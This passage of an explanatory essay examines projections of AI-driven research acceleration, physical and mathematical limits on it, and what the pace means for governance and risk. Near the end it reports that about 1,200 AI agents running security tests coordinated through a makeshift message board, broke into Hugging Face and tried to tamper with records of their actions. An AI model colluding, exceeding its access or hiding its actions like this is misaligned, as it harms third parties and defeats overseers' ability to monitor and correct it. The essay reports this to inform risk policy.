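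| Chan and colleagues, 1.5 years after full automation | 10 | Returns stay high and no bottleneck appears |
| Kurzweil, average for the 21st century | 200 | Technological change stays exponential |
| Kurzweil, 1,000 enhanced scientists | 877,000 | Greater intelligence multiplies the effect of speed and numbers |
| A billion-fold speed-up | 1,000,000,000 | |

The rows do not all measure the same kind of progress. Kurzweil meant technology in general, METR measured the ability of AI models, and Chan and colleagues projected software efficiency. But the choice of measure does not explain the gap of eight orders of magnitude between the recent projections and a billion.

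Cotra's square-root relation between research labour and the pace of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of what a billion-fold speed-up would require. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. If these replaced 2,000 people, research labour would rise 10,000-fold and algorithms would improve about 100 times as fast. A billion-fold speed-up would take 10^18 times the original labour, so the same chips would have to run 100 trillion times as many AI researchers as Chan and colleagues estimate.

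This calculation overstates the pace in some ways, because it ignores duplicated work and the chips that the AI researchers would occupy. It also leaves out the possibility that they would be much more intelligent than people, which could make progress faster. But the extra intelligence would have to raise the pace by a factor of ten million to make up the difference, and there is no evidence for an effect of that size.

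### What would end an acceleration

Energy limits the amount of computing. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s does roughly 10^12 calculations per joule. At that efficiency, Kurzweil's 10^35 calculations per second would need more than 500,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Better chips would greatly reduce this power use, but ordinary computers need at least 3 × 10^−21 joules or so to erase one bit of information at room temperature, a physical bound known as Landauer's limit. Even at this limit, with each calculation erasing only one bit, Kurzweil's computers would use about 15 times as much power as the whole world does today. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

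Other limits apply to what AI can learn. Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields where a computer cannot check the answers, so even unlimited computing power might not make a system better than people at everything. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where progress may depend on experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy.

Some systems are also hard to predict because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a billion times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 30 doublings, or two months. Ord argues more generally that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could still lose an unfair game.

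Mathematics can rule out an improvement. As Andreas Maier explained, OpenAI's proof of November 2026 shows that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no method can achieve a lower one, however intelligent its designer. For matrices a million rows wide, lowering the exponent from the previous best of about 2.37 reduces the computation by a factor of about five, ignoring each method's fixed overhead.

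The bound applies to very large matrices, so engineers can still speed up multiplication at the sizes chips handle, or design models that need less of it.

A ceiling may also give very little warning. Ord models one by subtracting a term from the growth equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Here f(A) is the rate of progress without a ceiling, and growth stops when f(A) reaches K. Suppose f(A) is proportional to A^1.5 and the ceiling is at A = 1,000,000. When A is 10,000, progress is only 0.1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. It falls to half the unlimited rate when A is about 630,000. A laboratory on such a curve could see almost perfect hyperbolic growth until shortly before growth ended.

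### What the speed means for risk

Much smaller accelerations than Kurzweil's could be dangerous. Ord's example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which packs a decade of progress into each year, involves no explosion in the mathematical sense. Suppose a government needs 18 months to write and pass a law on AI. In that time, AI makes 18 months of progress at the old pace, about two and a half years at 1.7 times that pace, and 15 years at ten times. With a tenfold speed-up, the law might be obsolete before it took effect, and a millionfold speed-up would make little further difference.

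Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a serious threshold. According to Cotra, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI a plausible cause of the speed-up. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

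Speed matters most where protective measures cannot keep up. In Chan and colleagues' comparison of viruses with vaccines, AI could help design both, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Computer security is more hopeful because AI can speed up both attack and defence, although organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

Faster progress could also bring bigger jumps between successive models. Ord warns that society would then have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in ability, and a state with such a lead might turn it into a military advantage.

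Other dangers do not require rapid acceleration. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were supposed to be working separately on security tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. AI progress at the time was far below ten times its old pace. As AI does more of the research, even gradually, people may also lose the skills they need to notice when something has gone wrong.

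A slower rise would still help, because it would leave more time in which AI could speed up safety research, and because AI might surpass people in a few fields years before most others, giving governments some warning. Governments can use that warning only if they know how fast AI is improving. Chan and colleagues want them to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms are improving, and to prepare their responses before an acceleration begins.
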